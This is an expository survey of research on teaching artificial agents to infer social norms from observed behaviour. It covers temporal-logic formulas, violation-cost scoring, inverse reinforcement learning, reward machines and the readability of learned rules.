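# Inferring norms from demonstrations, sanctions and violations

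## What it means to learn a norm from behavior

A norm is a rule that classifies behavior as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and that an agent is physically able to break. People learn many of their norms without reading them anywhere. Research on norm identification tries to give artificial agents the same ability. The agent watches the members of a community, and perhaps their reactions to one another, and infers the rules they hold each other to. Much of the research comes from the field of multi-agent systems, in which many software agents or robots share an environment, and some comes from robotics and cognitive science. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) lists earlier attempts based on data mining, plan recognition, Bayesian learning and inductive logic programming. Their test cases included littering, failing to tip in a restaurant,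 movement on a transport network, and proper conduct in a library as opposed to a boardroom.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learning norms from behavior, describes a new staff member's first day at a care home. The newcomer has to find out where to walk without disrupting residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written any of this down. A new care robot would face the same task.

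### Why learn norms instead of writing them down

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives two reasons for learning norms from behavior. People may have too many norms for anyone to program in advance, and the norms differ between cultures and over time.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) offers some evidence on how many norms there are. In what they describe as initial research, Malle and his colleagues asked people what one is supposed to do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Of the norms people named, 95% applied to only one scene. If that figure is roughly right, a short list of general rules will not cover much of daily life.

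There is better data on how norms vary across societies and change over time. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) had 25,422 people in 90 societies rate how appropriate 15 behaviors (crying, flirting, eating and so on) are in 10 situations, from a funeral to a city bus. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of purity and loyalty were more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behavior, but stricter about conduct that people saw as harmful in a particular situation. In the 26 societies with comparable data from twenty years earlier, norms had loosened overall but tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviors. A rulebook from the early 2000s would therefore be too strict about some behaviors and too lax about others, so loosening or tightening every rule would not correct it.

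Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), a summary of the same research, stresses that societies resemble each other far more than they differ. An agent that has the norms of one society therefore already has much of what it needs in another. Malle and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for robots, which would start with a set of legal, moral and social norms and update it from instruction and observation.

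Telling a newcomer the rules often fails in open systems, where agents come and go. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons. Communication may be too limited, the agents may lack a shared vocabulary, an informant may lie, and the norms may change after the newcomer has been told them. Some norms are also implicit, so there is no statement of them to pass on.

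Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, points out that norms written by hand in a formal logic allow provable guarantees about an agent's behavior but are rigid. Learned norms adapt, but they are not guaranteed to be good. Olson separates descriptive ethics, the study of what norms a population believes in, from prescriptive ethics, the study of what one should do. Norm identification is descriptive, so even a perfect learner will recover unjust norms as faithfully as just ones.

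### Identification, design and emergence

One problem closely related to norm identification is norm design, also called norm synthesis, in which somebody chooses rules to keep a system out of undesirable states. According to Cranefield and Dhiman, a central authority or trusted adviser usually monitors the agents, generates better norms when the old ones fail, and broadcasts them. An older engineering form is the electronic institution, which *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. A newcomer to such a system can look up its norms.

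Research on norm emergence examines how shared rules arise from repeated interaction without being designed. It studies the population as a whole and the conditions under which its members converge on a norm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) contrasts these emergent norms with prescribed ones, which are formal rules that come from outside.

Norm identification concerns what one observer can learn about a norm that is already in force, whoever made it. It overlaps a little with norm emergence, since agents that learn norms from each other also spread and alter them. It differs from trial-and-error learning, where an agent finds out what is acceptable by misbehaving and facing the consequences. Malle and colleagues think nobody would want a robot to experiment on people in that way.

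### Norms, permissions and physical limits

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in some context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that others follow it. The demand separates norms from popular habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to, but they do expect each other to stand in line to order.

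Researchers disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behavior backed by observable sanctions, meaning disapproval or punishment of what another agent did. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out, because a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever has to enforce it. Their broader definition is safer for a learner, which may otherwise conclude that a rule without visible punishment is not a rule.

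Deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with obligation and permission, shows how the basic categories fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) takes obligation as the starting point and writes OB p for "it is obligatory that p". The others follow:

- p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory: OB ¬p.
- p is permissible when its negation is not obligatory: ¬OB ¬p.
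- p is optional when neither p nor its negation is obligatory.

Permission in this sense is weak, meaning only the absence of a prohibition. A strong permission is an explicit exception to an obligation or prohibition. Cranefield and Dhiman use one in a simulated task where a robot arm moves colored blocks between three zones. After a red block has gone into zone 1, the arm must put the next block in zone 2, but it may put square blocks in zone 3. Without this permission, putting a square block in zone 3 could be a violation. They also show that a permission can have no effect. If no obligation covers green triangles, a rule permitting them in zone 1 doesn't change what the robot may do, and an observer could never tell from its behavior whether the community has that rule.

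Learning a norm also means distinguishing what is permitted from what is possible. Whatever is necessary happens, but obligations often go unmet. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts a car, which cannot drive through a wall, with a police officer, who should not ignore traffic laws. An observer who sees only that nobody does something may not know whether it is impossible or forbidden. Li and colleagues built their benchmark around this point. A move that breaks the norm remains available and draws a public sanction afterwards, so a newcomer cannot infer the norm from the list of moves the environment allows.

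### A traveler with two routes

We will use a small example from Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues throughout. A traveler wants to get from node a to node d on a map. There are two routes, one through b and one through c. A norm may forbid going through b, but the road through b is open whether or not the norm exists.

Most of the methods need a formal model of such a situation, commonly a Markov decision process (MDP). *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and an initial state. It adds a labeling function, which lists the propositions that are true in each state. For the traveler, the states are the four nodes, the actions are moves along the roads, and the only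 true proposition at each node is the node's name. MDPs usually also include a reward for the agent, but Kasenberg and Scheutz leave it out because their problem doesn't need one.

A trajectory is a path through the model, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, such as going from a to c and then from c to d. A trajectory is a demonstration if the learner assumes that the agent follows the norm at least most of the time. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. At node a, a traveler with no norm and no preference would choose b or c with probability one half each, while one who obeys a prohibition on b would always choose c. Some norms require a policy with memory. If travelers who came through b owed a toll at d, the right action at d would depend on their route as well as their present location.

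The probabilities matter because an action can have an unintended result. Suppose a traveler who sets out for c takes a wrong turn one time in ten and ends up in b. When that happens, the trajectory includes a visit to b that the traveler didn't choose. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore distinguish explaining what happened from explaining what the agent expected to happen.

Many of these methods write the norm in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to propositional logic for making statements about sequences.

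| Operator | Meaning | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | always, from now on | G ¬b | never enter b |
| F | now or at some later step | F d | reach d eventually |
| X | at the next step | G(a → X c) | after a, go to c next |
| U | until | ¬d U c | stay out of d until you have visited c |

The route through c satisfies all four formulas. The route through b satisfies only F d.

LTL is awkward for this purpose in two ways. First, its formulas are true or false of infinite sequences, but every record of behavior is finite. A traveler breaks G ¬b on entering b, but one who has only reached c has not yet broken F d. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore count a breach of an "eventually" norm only at the end of the path. Second, as Kasenberg notes, LTL has no operators for obligation or permission. G ¬b is equally true of a traveler who obeys a prohibition, one who dislikes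 b and one who cannot reach it. It expresses a norm only when somebody uses it as a standard for behavior. Similarly, a strong permission has to be written into the rule it limits, so "never enter b, except at night" becomes G(b → night).

### What the evidence can show

An observer who sees the traveler go through c once learns little, because a traveler who tossed a coin would take c half the time. Ten such trips in a row would have a 1 in 1,024 chance under the coin toss, so the observer can reasonably reject that explanation. But the traveler may simply prefer c, and distinguishing a mere regularity from a norm is a hard problem. Malle and colleagues suggest looking at whether the behavior is a burden. If the road through b is shorter and people still go through c, a norm is more likely. In their example, many people on a hot beach eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only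 standing in line is a burden to the person doing it.

Compliance with a prohibition is also easy to miss, because there is often no behavior to observe. Only someone who knows that b was an option can see that the traveler avoided it. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues explicitly assume that their observer knows the available routes and can infer where the traveler is heading.

A trip through b is harder to interpret. If there is a norm against b, the trip violates it, but nothing in the trajectory shows that. Taken alone, the trip is evidence that no such norm exists. The strength of that evidence depends on the non-compliance rate, which is the share of behavior in which agents choose without regard to the norm (and may comply with it by accident).

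A bystander's reaction can be evidence of a norm, because people can recognize an angry shout, or a police officer writing a ticket, before they know what rule is at stake. If someone shouts when the traveler enters b, the observer has good reason to suspect a norm but doesn't yet know its content. The offense might be entering b at all, entering b straight from a, or failing to go to c. There might also be no offense, since people sometimes punish for private reasons. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by assuming that a signal doesn't identify the norm, and that the observer cannot tell a proper sanction from a spiteful one. If bystanders usually react to violations, their silence when the traveler passes through b is evidence that b is allowed.

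Malle and colleagues observe that people express disapproval less often in societies that mostly follow their norms, which are the societies where one would most like to train a robot. Praise doesn't make up for the missing disapproval, because people are rarely praised for routine compliance such as standing in line. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) includes the detection of prohibitions without any enforcement among its research questions. The scarcity of sanctions is a strong practical argument for methods that can use compliance and sanctions together.

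None of this evidence shows how much one norm matters relative to another. To learn that, the observer needs to see a norm conflict, which Kasenberg defines as a situation where the probability of obeying all one's norms at once is zero. Suppose the traveler is obliged to reach d and forbidden to enter b, and the road through c closes. The traveler must either go through b, breaking the prohibition, or stay at a, breaking the obligation. Going through b shows that the obligation matters more to the traveler, at least on that occasion. When c is open, the traveler can obey both norms by going that way, so even thousands of such trips would not show which norm matters more. Kasenberg represents the norms' relative importance by giving each one a nonnegative number, called its priority weight.

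### What the learner returns

Some methods return a readable rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz search for short LTL formulas that explain the observed trajectories, so the output for the traveler might be G ¬b. A person can check such a formula, and a planning program can apply it on a different map. The main alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which explains the same behavior with a reward function. Researchers disagree about whether rewards can replace explicit norms. Malle and colleagues argue that an agent that learns only how to behave, without representing its norms, cannot state what it has learned or notice that two norms conflict.

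Other methods return a degree of support for each of many rules. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues compute the odds of each candidate norm against the hypothesis that no norm is in force. Cranefield and Dhiman approximate a probability distribution over all the rules that a grammar can generate. Li and colleagues test language-model agents that use a looser method, keeping a plain-language description of the norm with a confidence score.

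The difference matters when two rules fit the behavior equally well. On the traveler's map, "never enter b" and "after a, go to c next" allow exactly the same trips, which makes them behaviorally equivalent norms. A learner that reports one formula has to pick between them, perhaps because one is shorter, and its output doesn't show that the other was possible, while a distribution can include both. Either rule is enough to avoid violations as long as the map stays the same. But if a new road opens from a to d through a fifth node, e, the first rule allows the traveler to take it and the second forbids it.

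## Inferring a temporal-logic norm by comparing demonstrations with random behavior

To infer a formula such as G ¬b ("never enter b") from behavior, Kasenberg and Scheutz score each candidate formula by how much better the demonstrator satisfies it than an agent that picks its actions at random. A good explanation is a formula that the demonstrator mostly satisfies and that a random agent often breaks. Counting how many demonstrations satisfy each formula would not be enough, because every possible demonstration satisfies G ⊤, where ⊤ stands for a statement that is true by definition. That formula would get a perfect score without ruling anything out.

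Earlier researchers had used genetic programming to find temporal-logic descriptions of finite state machines. Kasenberg and Scheutz adapted the idea to agents whose actions have uncertain results and added a graded measure of how badly a sequence of events breaks a formula.

### Violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz measure how badly a sequence violates a formula by letting the learner delete time steps until the remaining sequence satisfies it. Each deleted step t adds γ^t to a total, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The violation cost is the smallest total for which the remaining sequence satisfies the formula. This measure can distinguish an agent that slips once from one that never complies. Scoring a sequence 0 if it satisfies the formula and 1 if it doesn't would treat the two the same.

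Suppose the formula is G p ("p is always true"), γ = 0.9, and the steps are numbered from 0. If p is false only at step 1, the learner deletes that step, and the cost is 0.9. If p is false at steps 1 and 3, the cost is 0.9 + 0.9³ = 1.629. If p is never true, the learner must delete every step, and the cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the maximum.

The discount keeps the penalty for an endless sequence finite, but it also makes early violations count for more than late ones, which few real norms do. A single violation at step 20 adds a penalty of only 0.12.

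Deletion also suits some norms better than others, because it can remove an offense but can't add an event that never happened. If a traveler never reaches d, no deletion makes F d true, so the traveler gets the maximum cost even after coming very close.

### From a formula to a number

To compute violation costs for a policy, the learner first translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite state machine that changes state according to which propositions are true at each time step. The automaton for G ¬b needs two states, "intact" and "broken". It starts in "intact", moves to "broken" the first time b is true, and stays there. Because LTL formulas concern infinite sequences, the automaton accepts or rejects a sequence according to the states it keeps returning to. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets of states, and it accepts if, for at least one pair,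 it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For G ¬b, it must visit "broken" only finitely often (in practice never) and "intact" infinitely often.

The learner then combines the automaton with the MDP into a product MDP, whose states are pairs of an MDP state and an automaton state. On the traveler's map from the previous section, the single state d becomes (d, intact) for someone who arrives through c and (d, broken) for someone who arrives through b. The product state records as much of the past as is needed to evaluate the formula, so a policy based only on the current product state can still depend on history.

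To model deletions, the agent makes a second choice at every time step alongside its ordinary action. It can let the automaton read the new state, with no penalty, or suspend the automaton for that step, with a penalty of 1 before discounting. Kasenberg and Scheutz add an artificial state before the start so that the agent can skip step 0 as well.

The learner must also find the parts of the product where an agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula. Any state from which the agent can no longer reach such a part gets a fixed cost of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example. Without this fixed cost, the agent would never incur the cost of skipping anything, and every formula would have a cost of zero.

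The remaining costs come from a Bellman update, a standard method of working out long-run values by repeatedly revising each state's value in light of its neighbors':

Viol(s, q) ← Σₐ π(a | s, q) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · min{1 + γ Viol(s′, q), γ Viol(s′, q′)}

Here s is the MDP state, q the automaton state, π the policy, P the transition probability, and q′ the state the automaton would move to after reading s′. The first term in the braces is the cost of skipping the new state s′, and the second is the cost of letting the automaton read it. The update takes the smaller of the two for each possible new state and averages over new states and actions. The learner repeats the update until the values converge.

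Suppose a random traveler starts at a, takes either road with probability one half, and stays at d after arriving. If the traveler enters b, letting the automaton read b leads to "broken" and a violation cost of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Skipping b has a lower violation cost of 1, with none afterwards. The road through c has a violation cost of 0. The average at a is therefore 0.5, and discounting by one more step, for the artificial state before the start, gives an expected violation cost of 0.45.

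### Subtracting the random agent

A traveler who always goes through c has a violation cost of 0 for G ¬b. Subtracting the random traveler's 0.45 gives a score of −0.45, and lower scores are better. The formula G ⊤ has a violation cost of 0 for both travelers, so its score is 0 − 0 = 0, and it no longer has an unfair advantage.

The same subtraction gives F d a score of 0 because every road on this map leads to d. The learner therefore cannot detect an obligation to reach d, even if travelers are under a strict one. In general, the method misses any norm that the environment makes hard to break.

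The baseline also depends on how the modeler divides the actions. With nine roads through b and one through c, the random traveler's cost rises to 0.81, so avoiding b looks like stronger evidence of a norm. That makes sense if the roads are real alternatives, but less sense if the modeler has described one road in nine ways.

### What happened and what the agent expected

Kasenberg and Scheutz propose two versions of the score. The state-based version uses only the states that the demonstrator visited. The record doesn't show which steps to treat as skipped, so an algorithm goes through it step by step and keeps the lowest-cost way of reaching each possible automaton state. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts at random after the record ends. They admit that this is probably false, but assuming continued obedience would credit the demonstrator with compliance that nobody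 observed. The final score is the sum, over all demonstrations, of each demonstration's cost minus the random agent's expected cost.

The action-based version scores the demonstrator's choices by what they could be expected to achieve. It uses the same interpretation of the record to assign each action to a product state and collects the actions seen in each state. It then builds a policy that chooses with equal probability among the actions seen in the current state, or among all available actions if the learner saw none there. The score is that policy's violation cost minus the random policy's.

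SlimChance, a test domain with two states and two actions, shows why the difference matters. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad state, while "notry" always leads to the bad state. A demonstrator pursuing G good produced three demonstrations of ten steps each. It tried at every step and reached the good state once, which was lucky, since the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts was about 26%.

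The state-based version usually failed here. In 18 of 20 runs it returned only G ⊥, a formula that nothing can satisfy, and in the other two it found G good. Kasenberg and Scheutz report a score of about −0.31 for both formulas. They don't explain the score for G ⊥, which is odd because an unsatisfiable formula should in principle give the demonstrator no advantage over a random agent. The action-based version found G good in all 20 runs. A demonstrator that always tries to reach the good state is twice as likely as the random agent to reach it at each step, and this is visible in the actions even when the attempts fail.

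Some action-based runs also returned longer formulas that fit better. One, G(good ∨ X good), requires the state to be good now or at the next step. It scored −0.94, against −0.46 for G good, probably because one success satisfies the looser norm at two time steps. If fit were the only criterion, the learner would have chosen a looser norm than the one the demonstrator was following.

A single lapse by the demonstrator can make the action-based version miss a norm. This didn't show up in SlimChance because the demonstrator there never lapsed. Suppose a traveler goes through c nine times and through b once. In the state-based version, the ten trips have a total violation cost of 0.9, compared with 4.5 for ten random trips, so G ¬b still scores well. In the action-based version, both roads are in the set of actions seen at a. The learner gives them equal probability, as the random traveler does,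 and the score of G ¬b falls to 0. One lapse in a thousand trips would have the same effect. Weighting each action by how often the demonstrator chose it would solve this problem.

Neither version accounts for the amount of evidence. Ten identical trips through c multiply every formula's state-based score by ten and leave the action-based scores unchanged, so the formulas rank the same as after one trip. Yet ten trips are far stronger evidence than one, as the example of the coin-tossing traveler showed. The scores measure how well a formula separates the recorded behavior from random behavior, but not how likely it is that the separation arose by chance.

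### Trading fit against length

Long formulas can fit almost anything, so the learner also minimizes length, measured by the number of symbols. G good has two symbols and G ¬b has three. The learner doesn't assign fixed weights to length and fit, so it returns all the Pareto-efficient formulas it finds, meaning those that no other formula improves on in one respect without being worse in the other. A person then has to choose among them.

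Kasenberg and Scheutz searched only formulas beginning with G, using NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them, makes random changes, and favors the formulas with the best combinations of fit and length. Each run had a population of 100 and lasted 50 generations.

The two equivalent rules from the traveler's map, "never enter b" and "after a, go to c next", get different scores under this arrangement. Under the first rule, the random traveler skips b and is penalized only on trips that go there. Under the second, the step to skip is the visit to a, and the Bellman update makes that choice on arrival at a, before the random traveler has picked a road. Skipping a adds a penalty of 1 every time, which is less than the average penalty of 0.9 × (0.5 × 9) = 4.05 for reading a and risking a trip through b. For a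 traveler who always goes through c, the longer rule therefore scores −1 and the shorter one −0.45. The longer rule fits better, mainly because of when the random traveler has to decide what to skip, so neither rule beats the other on both fit and length.

The second test domain, CleaningWorld, has a vacuum-cleaning robot with a limited battery. The robot can vacuum, dock, undock or wait. The demonstrator followed G((X vacuum) U roomClean), which roughly means "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Since nothing in this domain is random, the three demonstrations were identical. The robot vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again. This reduced the dirt from five units to one, so the room was never clean during the recording.

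| | SlimChance | CleaningWorld |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 2 and 2 | 77 and 5 |
| Formula behind the demonstrations | G good | G((X vacuum) U roomClean) |
| Runs returning it, state-based | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Runs returning it, action-based | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average time, state-based | 3 minutes | 5 hours 19 minutes |
| Average time, action-based | 6 minutes | 9 hours 9 minutes |

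All 20 runs of both versions returned G roomClean ("the room is always clean") and G F roomClean ("the room will always be clean again at some point"). The search also found the original formula, but G F roomClean replaced it because it has three symbols instead of five and a slightly better score. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that G roomClean is arguably the better description, since it is simpler and produces the same behavior.

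That defense works for predicting this robot in this room, but it is weaker if the aim is to learn a norm, because the original rule is about vacuuming, which the learned rules don't mention. If the robot could also clean the room by throwing the dirty rug out of the window, it would satisfy "the room is always clean" sooner that way than by vacuuming. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a future learner could ask for demonstrations in altered environments, which might distinguish such rules.

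They regard the method's poor scaling as its main drawback. The time for one round of updates grows with the square of the number of MDP states, and also with the numbers of actions and automaton states. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so the search tends to find simple rules that fit fairly well and miss complicated rules that fit better. The method also assumes that the learner sees the full state of the environment, knows the transition probabilities and watches an agent acting alone.

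### Memory and rules about the past

The main rival approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers rewards instead of formulas. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argued that IRL is inadequate for teaching machines to behave ethically, partly because standard IRL cannot express rules that depend on the past. It learns Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Any such reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

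Their example has three states in a row. The norms require the agent to cross from one end to the other and then back, so the right move in the middle depends on where the agent came from. A policy with one fixed action for the middle state must get one direction wrong.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested this limitation with a simulated care robot. At each time step, the patient has a 10% chance of signaling consent to care and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The robot should give care whenever the latest signal was consent, but the state shows a signal only at the moment it occurs. In each of 500 trials, an IRL learner received 30 demonstrations of 30 steps from an agent that obeyed the norm. In every trial, the learner did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps, which is about as often as if it had chosen by coin toss.

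The comparison was one-sided, because Kasenberg and colleagues didn't report running norm inference on the care task. They argued that norm inference could find the norm in principle, but expected the search to take a long time. The formula for the consent norm has 15 symbols, three times as many as the CleaningWorld formula that the search failed to return.

Kasenberg and colleagues tried norm inference on demonstrators that had no norms. In 50 trials on a four-by-four grid, each demonstrator maximized randomly generated rewards. The learner inferred formulas and acted on them, and it often collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The result is encouraging for prediction, but if the method can fit a norm to an agent that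 has none, finding a formula that fits is weak evidence that a norm exists.

Adding the patient's current wishes to the state might solve the problem in the care experiment, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording the entire past doesn't help either, because the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not generalize. They concede that a learner might work out what to remember while learning the reward.

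Reward machines make this possible. A reward machine is a finite state machine that reads the labels of the states an agent visits and issues rewards based on both those labels and the machine's current state. Combining it with an MDP gives a product much like the one that Kasenberg and Scheutz build from a formula. The consent norm would need only two machine states, one for when consent is in force and one for when it isn't.

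Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, inferred such machines from behavior alone. They assumed that the demonstrator favors actions with higher long-term reward but sometimes errs, and searched for the most probable machine by making random changes, large at first and then smaller. One of their three grid worlds has a rule that depends on past events. An agent that gets wet should dry off with a towel before it recharges. The learner matched the demonstrator's average reward in that world and exceeded it in the other two, where it avoided some of the demonstrator's mistakes. They gave the learner substantial help, including the correct number of machine states, the possible reward values and between 100 and 1,000 recorded episodes.

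In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) learn a reward machine from an agent's policy. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. Their algorithm uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that satisfies all such constraints. They prove that this machine produces the same behavior as the true one, provided the learner knows the agent's policy for long enough histories. In a patrol task with 16 locations and a four-state machine, the guarantee requires histories of 256 steps, but six steps were enough in practice. The solver needed less than a second.

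The guarantee assumes exact knowledge of the policy, and Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a finite set of demonstrations to future research. They also report a case resembling a prohibition, in which a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a "bad" one. The robot acts at random after it succeeds or fails, so its later behavior looks the same in both cases. When the algorithm was allowed four machine states, it found more than 1,000 machines consistent with the policy.

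The argument about time therefore counts only against rewards without memory. Violation cost is also a kind of negative reward on the states of a product MDP, so one could describe norm inference as IRL restricted to the rewards that short formulas can generate. That restriction may still be useful if people can read the formulas.

### Can people read the formulas?

The evidence on readability is not good. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the papers' authors. They then tested 62 participants on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also express time limits and numerical thresholds. Participants saw a game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that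 met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. People also tended to approve specifications that allowed the team to lose, which is a dangerous mistake when checking a learned norm for loopholes.

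*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with 55 people and asked some of them to construct example plans before answering. Accuracy was 65% on a question with two possible answers. Constructing examples made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

These specifications were much longer than anything Kasenberg and Scheutz's method returned. Siu and colleagues used 17 to 49 symbols and Hurley and colleagues used 43 to 97, whereas G roomClean has two. Short LTL formulas may well be readable, at least with training. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who had learned LTL. According to Siu and colleagues, it found that people showed many misconceptions, for instance about "until", when translating English into LTL, but did well when translating LTL into English. The readability claim is plausible for rules as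 small as those the method can currently find, but doubtful for the more complicated rules that supposedly make temporal logic necessary.

### Justifying what the agent did

Arnold and colleagues also argued that a robot should be able to give reasons for its actions. It might stand in line because it wants a ticket or because waiting in line is the norm, and a reward function inferred from people's behavior doesn't distinguish between these reasons. They add that an opaque reward is hard to correct. In their example, an agent learns to shoplift because the risk of punishment is too small to outweigh the gain. IRL applied to its behavior would teach a second agent to shoplift, and that agent would be hard to talk out of it.

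Explicit rules make it possible for an agent to explain its decisions. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that can report its rules and how far it violated them. It answers "why" questions by comparing what it did with what it could have done instead. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) develops explanations for agents that plan with several temporal-logic objectives at once. In both papers the agent is given its rules. An agent that has inferred its rules can answer just as fluently but be wrong about the community's reasons. After learning from CleaningWorld, for example, it would explain that the room must always be clean, when the demonstrator's rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean.

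Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explicit norms much as Malle and colleagues do, because an agent can cite them even when they conflict. But their own learner shows that explicit norms can easily mislead. If the demonstrations contain only one action in a state, the learner records that action as obligatory. If they contain several, it records them all as permitted and treats everything else as forbidden.

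Scheutz and Little tried this in a simulated supermarket where the task was to fetch a shopping basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had recorded an obligation for 278 of the 349 relevant floor squares, usually to walk in a particular direction. The researchers acknowledge that an action recorded as obligatory may simply be the best one available, and that a "forbidden" action may only be inefficient. A second algorithm, which compared two complete shopping trips, produced more sensible rules, such as that the shopper must at some point have a basket and must at some point pay.

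### Speed

Kasenberg and Scheutz conceded in 2017 that their examples don't show an advantage over IRL. A reward for being in the good state would capture SlimChance, and a reward for a clean room would capture CleaningWorld. They wrote that IRL might easily recover both rewards, and would probably do so faster than their method. They offered the examples to show that their approach could work.

Scheutz and Little had a worse experience with IRL. Their implementation of maximum-entropy IRL, a common version of the method, took about 50 hours on the basket task, which has 437 states. It did recover a reward similar to the one behind the demonstrations, with 1,000 points for reaching the basket and a loss of one point per step. The original reward also included a 50-point penalty for each norm violation, but they don't mention one when describing the recovered reward, so IRL may have learned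 the task without the norms.

This is one implementation on one task, and Scheutz and Little didn't time the LTL method on that task. But they say their group's earlier LTL methods were feasible only in small domains. In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues called efficient inference of logical norms an open problem. They pointed to a faster search by Vazquez-Chanlatte and others, which works only for rules that an observer can judge true or false within a fixed number of steps.

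## Other methods for learning logical formulas from demonstrations

Kasenberg and Scheutz judge a formula by how much better the demonstrator satisfies it than a random agent does. Other researchers compare good behavior with behavior labeled as bad. Still others calculate how probable each formula is given the behavior, or look for the strictest formula that the good behavior satisfies.

These methods can return different formulas for the same behavior. Suppose the traveler's map has a third route from a to d, through e, and an observer has a record of three trips. The trips a–c–d and a–e–d were acceptable, and the trip a–b–d broke the norm G ¬b ("never enter b").

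### Separating good behavior from bad

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, search for the smallest LTL formula that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. A trace is a record of which propositions were true at each time step, and the size of a formula is its number of distinct subformulas. Without the preference for small formulas, the problem would be trivial, because a learner could write down the first time step at which each good trace differs from each bad one and combine these statements into one formula. That formula would separate the given traces but would not be useful for judging new behavior.

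Their algorithm checks whether a suitable formula of size 1 exists, then size 2, and so on. It translates each check into propositional logic and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a set of constraints. Some of the variables describe the unknown formula, such as which operator is at each position and which parts it applies to. Others record whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each trace. The constraints ensure that these values are consistent with the meaning of the LTL operators, and that the whole formula is true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one. The first size for which the solver succeeds is the smallest possible, and the solver's assignment gives the formula.

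If the observer had seen only a–c–d and a–b–d, the smallest separating formulas would have size 2. One is F c ("visit c eventually"), which requires visiting c instead of prohibiting b. The trip through e rules out F c, and the smallest separating formulas then have size 3. These include both G ¬b and X ¬b ("don't go to b next"), which would let a traveler reach b later through c. Neider and Gavran's algorithm does not rank formulas of the same size, although a user can have it generate further solutions.

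In tests on 192 artificial sets of 50 to 5,000 traces, the algorithm frequently timed out on sets of more than about 2,000. A second version runs the solver on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With the best settings, it never timed out and took 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were 1.41 times as large on average, though about 70% were as small as possible.

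Requiring perfect separation makes the method fragile. If someone mislabels a second a–b–d trip as good, the same trace is in both sets and no formula can separate them. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes a remedy by Gaglione and others, who let the solver misclassify some traces and minimize the share it gets wrong. Sometimes the label is right but the record of events is wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) handles this by considering the traces that could have produced each record, measuring their distance from the record by the number of positions that differ. In its experiments, the learned formulas matched the original ones more closely than those from existing SAT methods.

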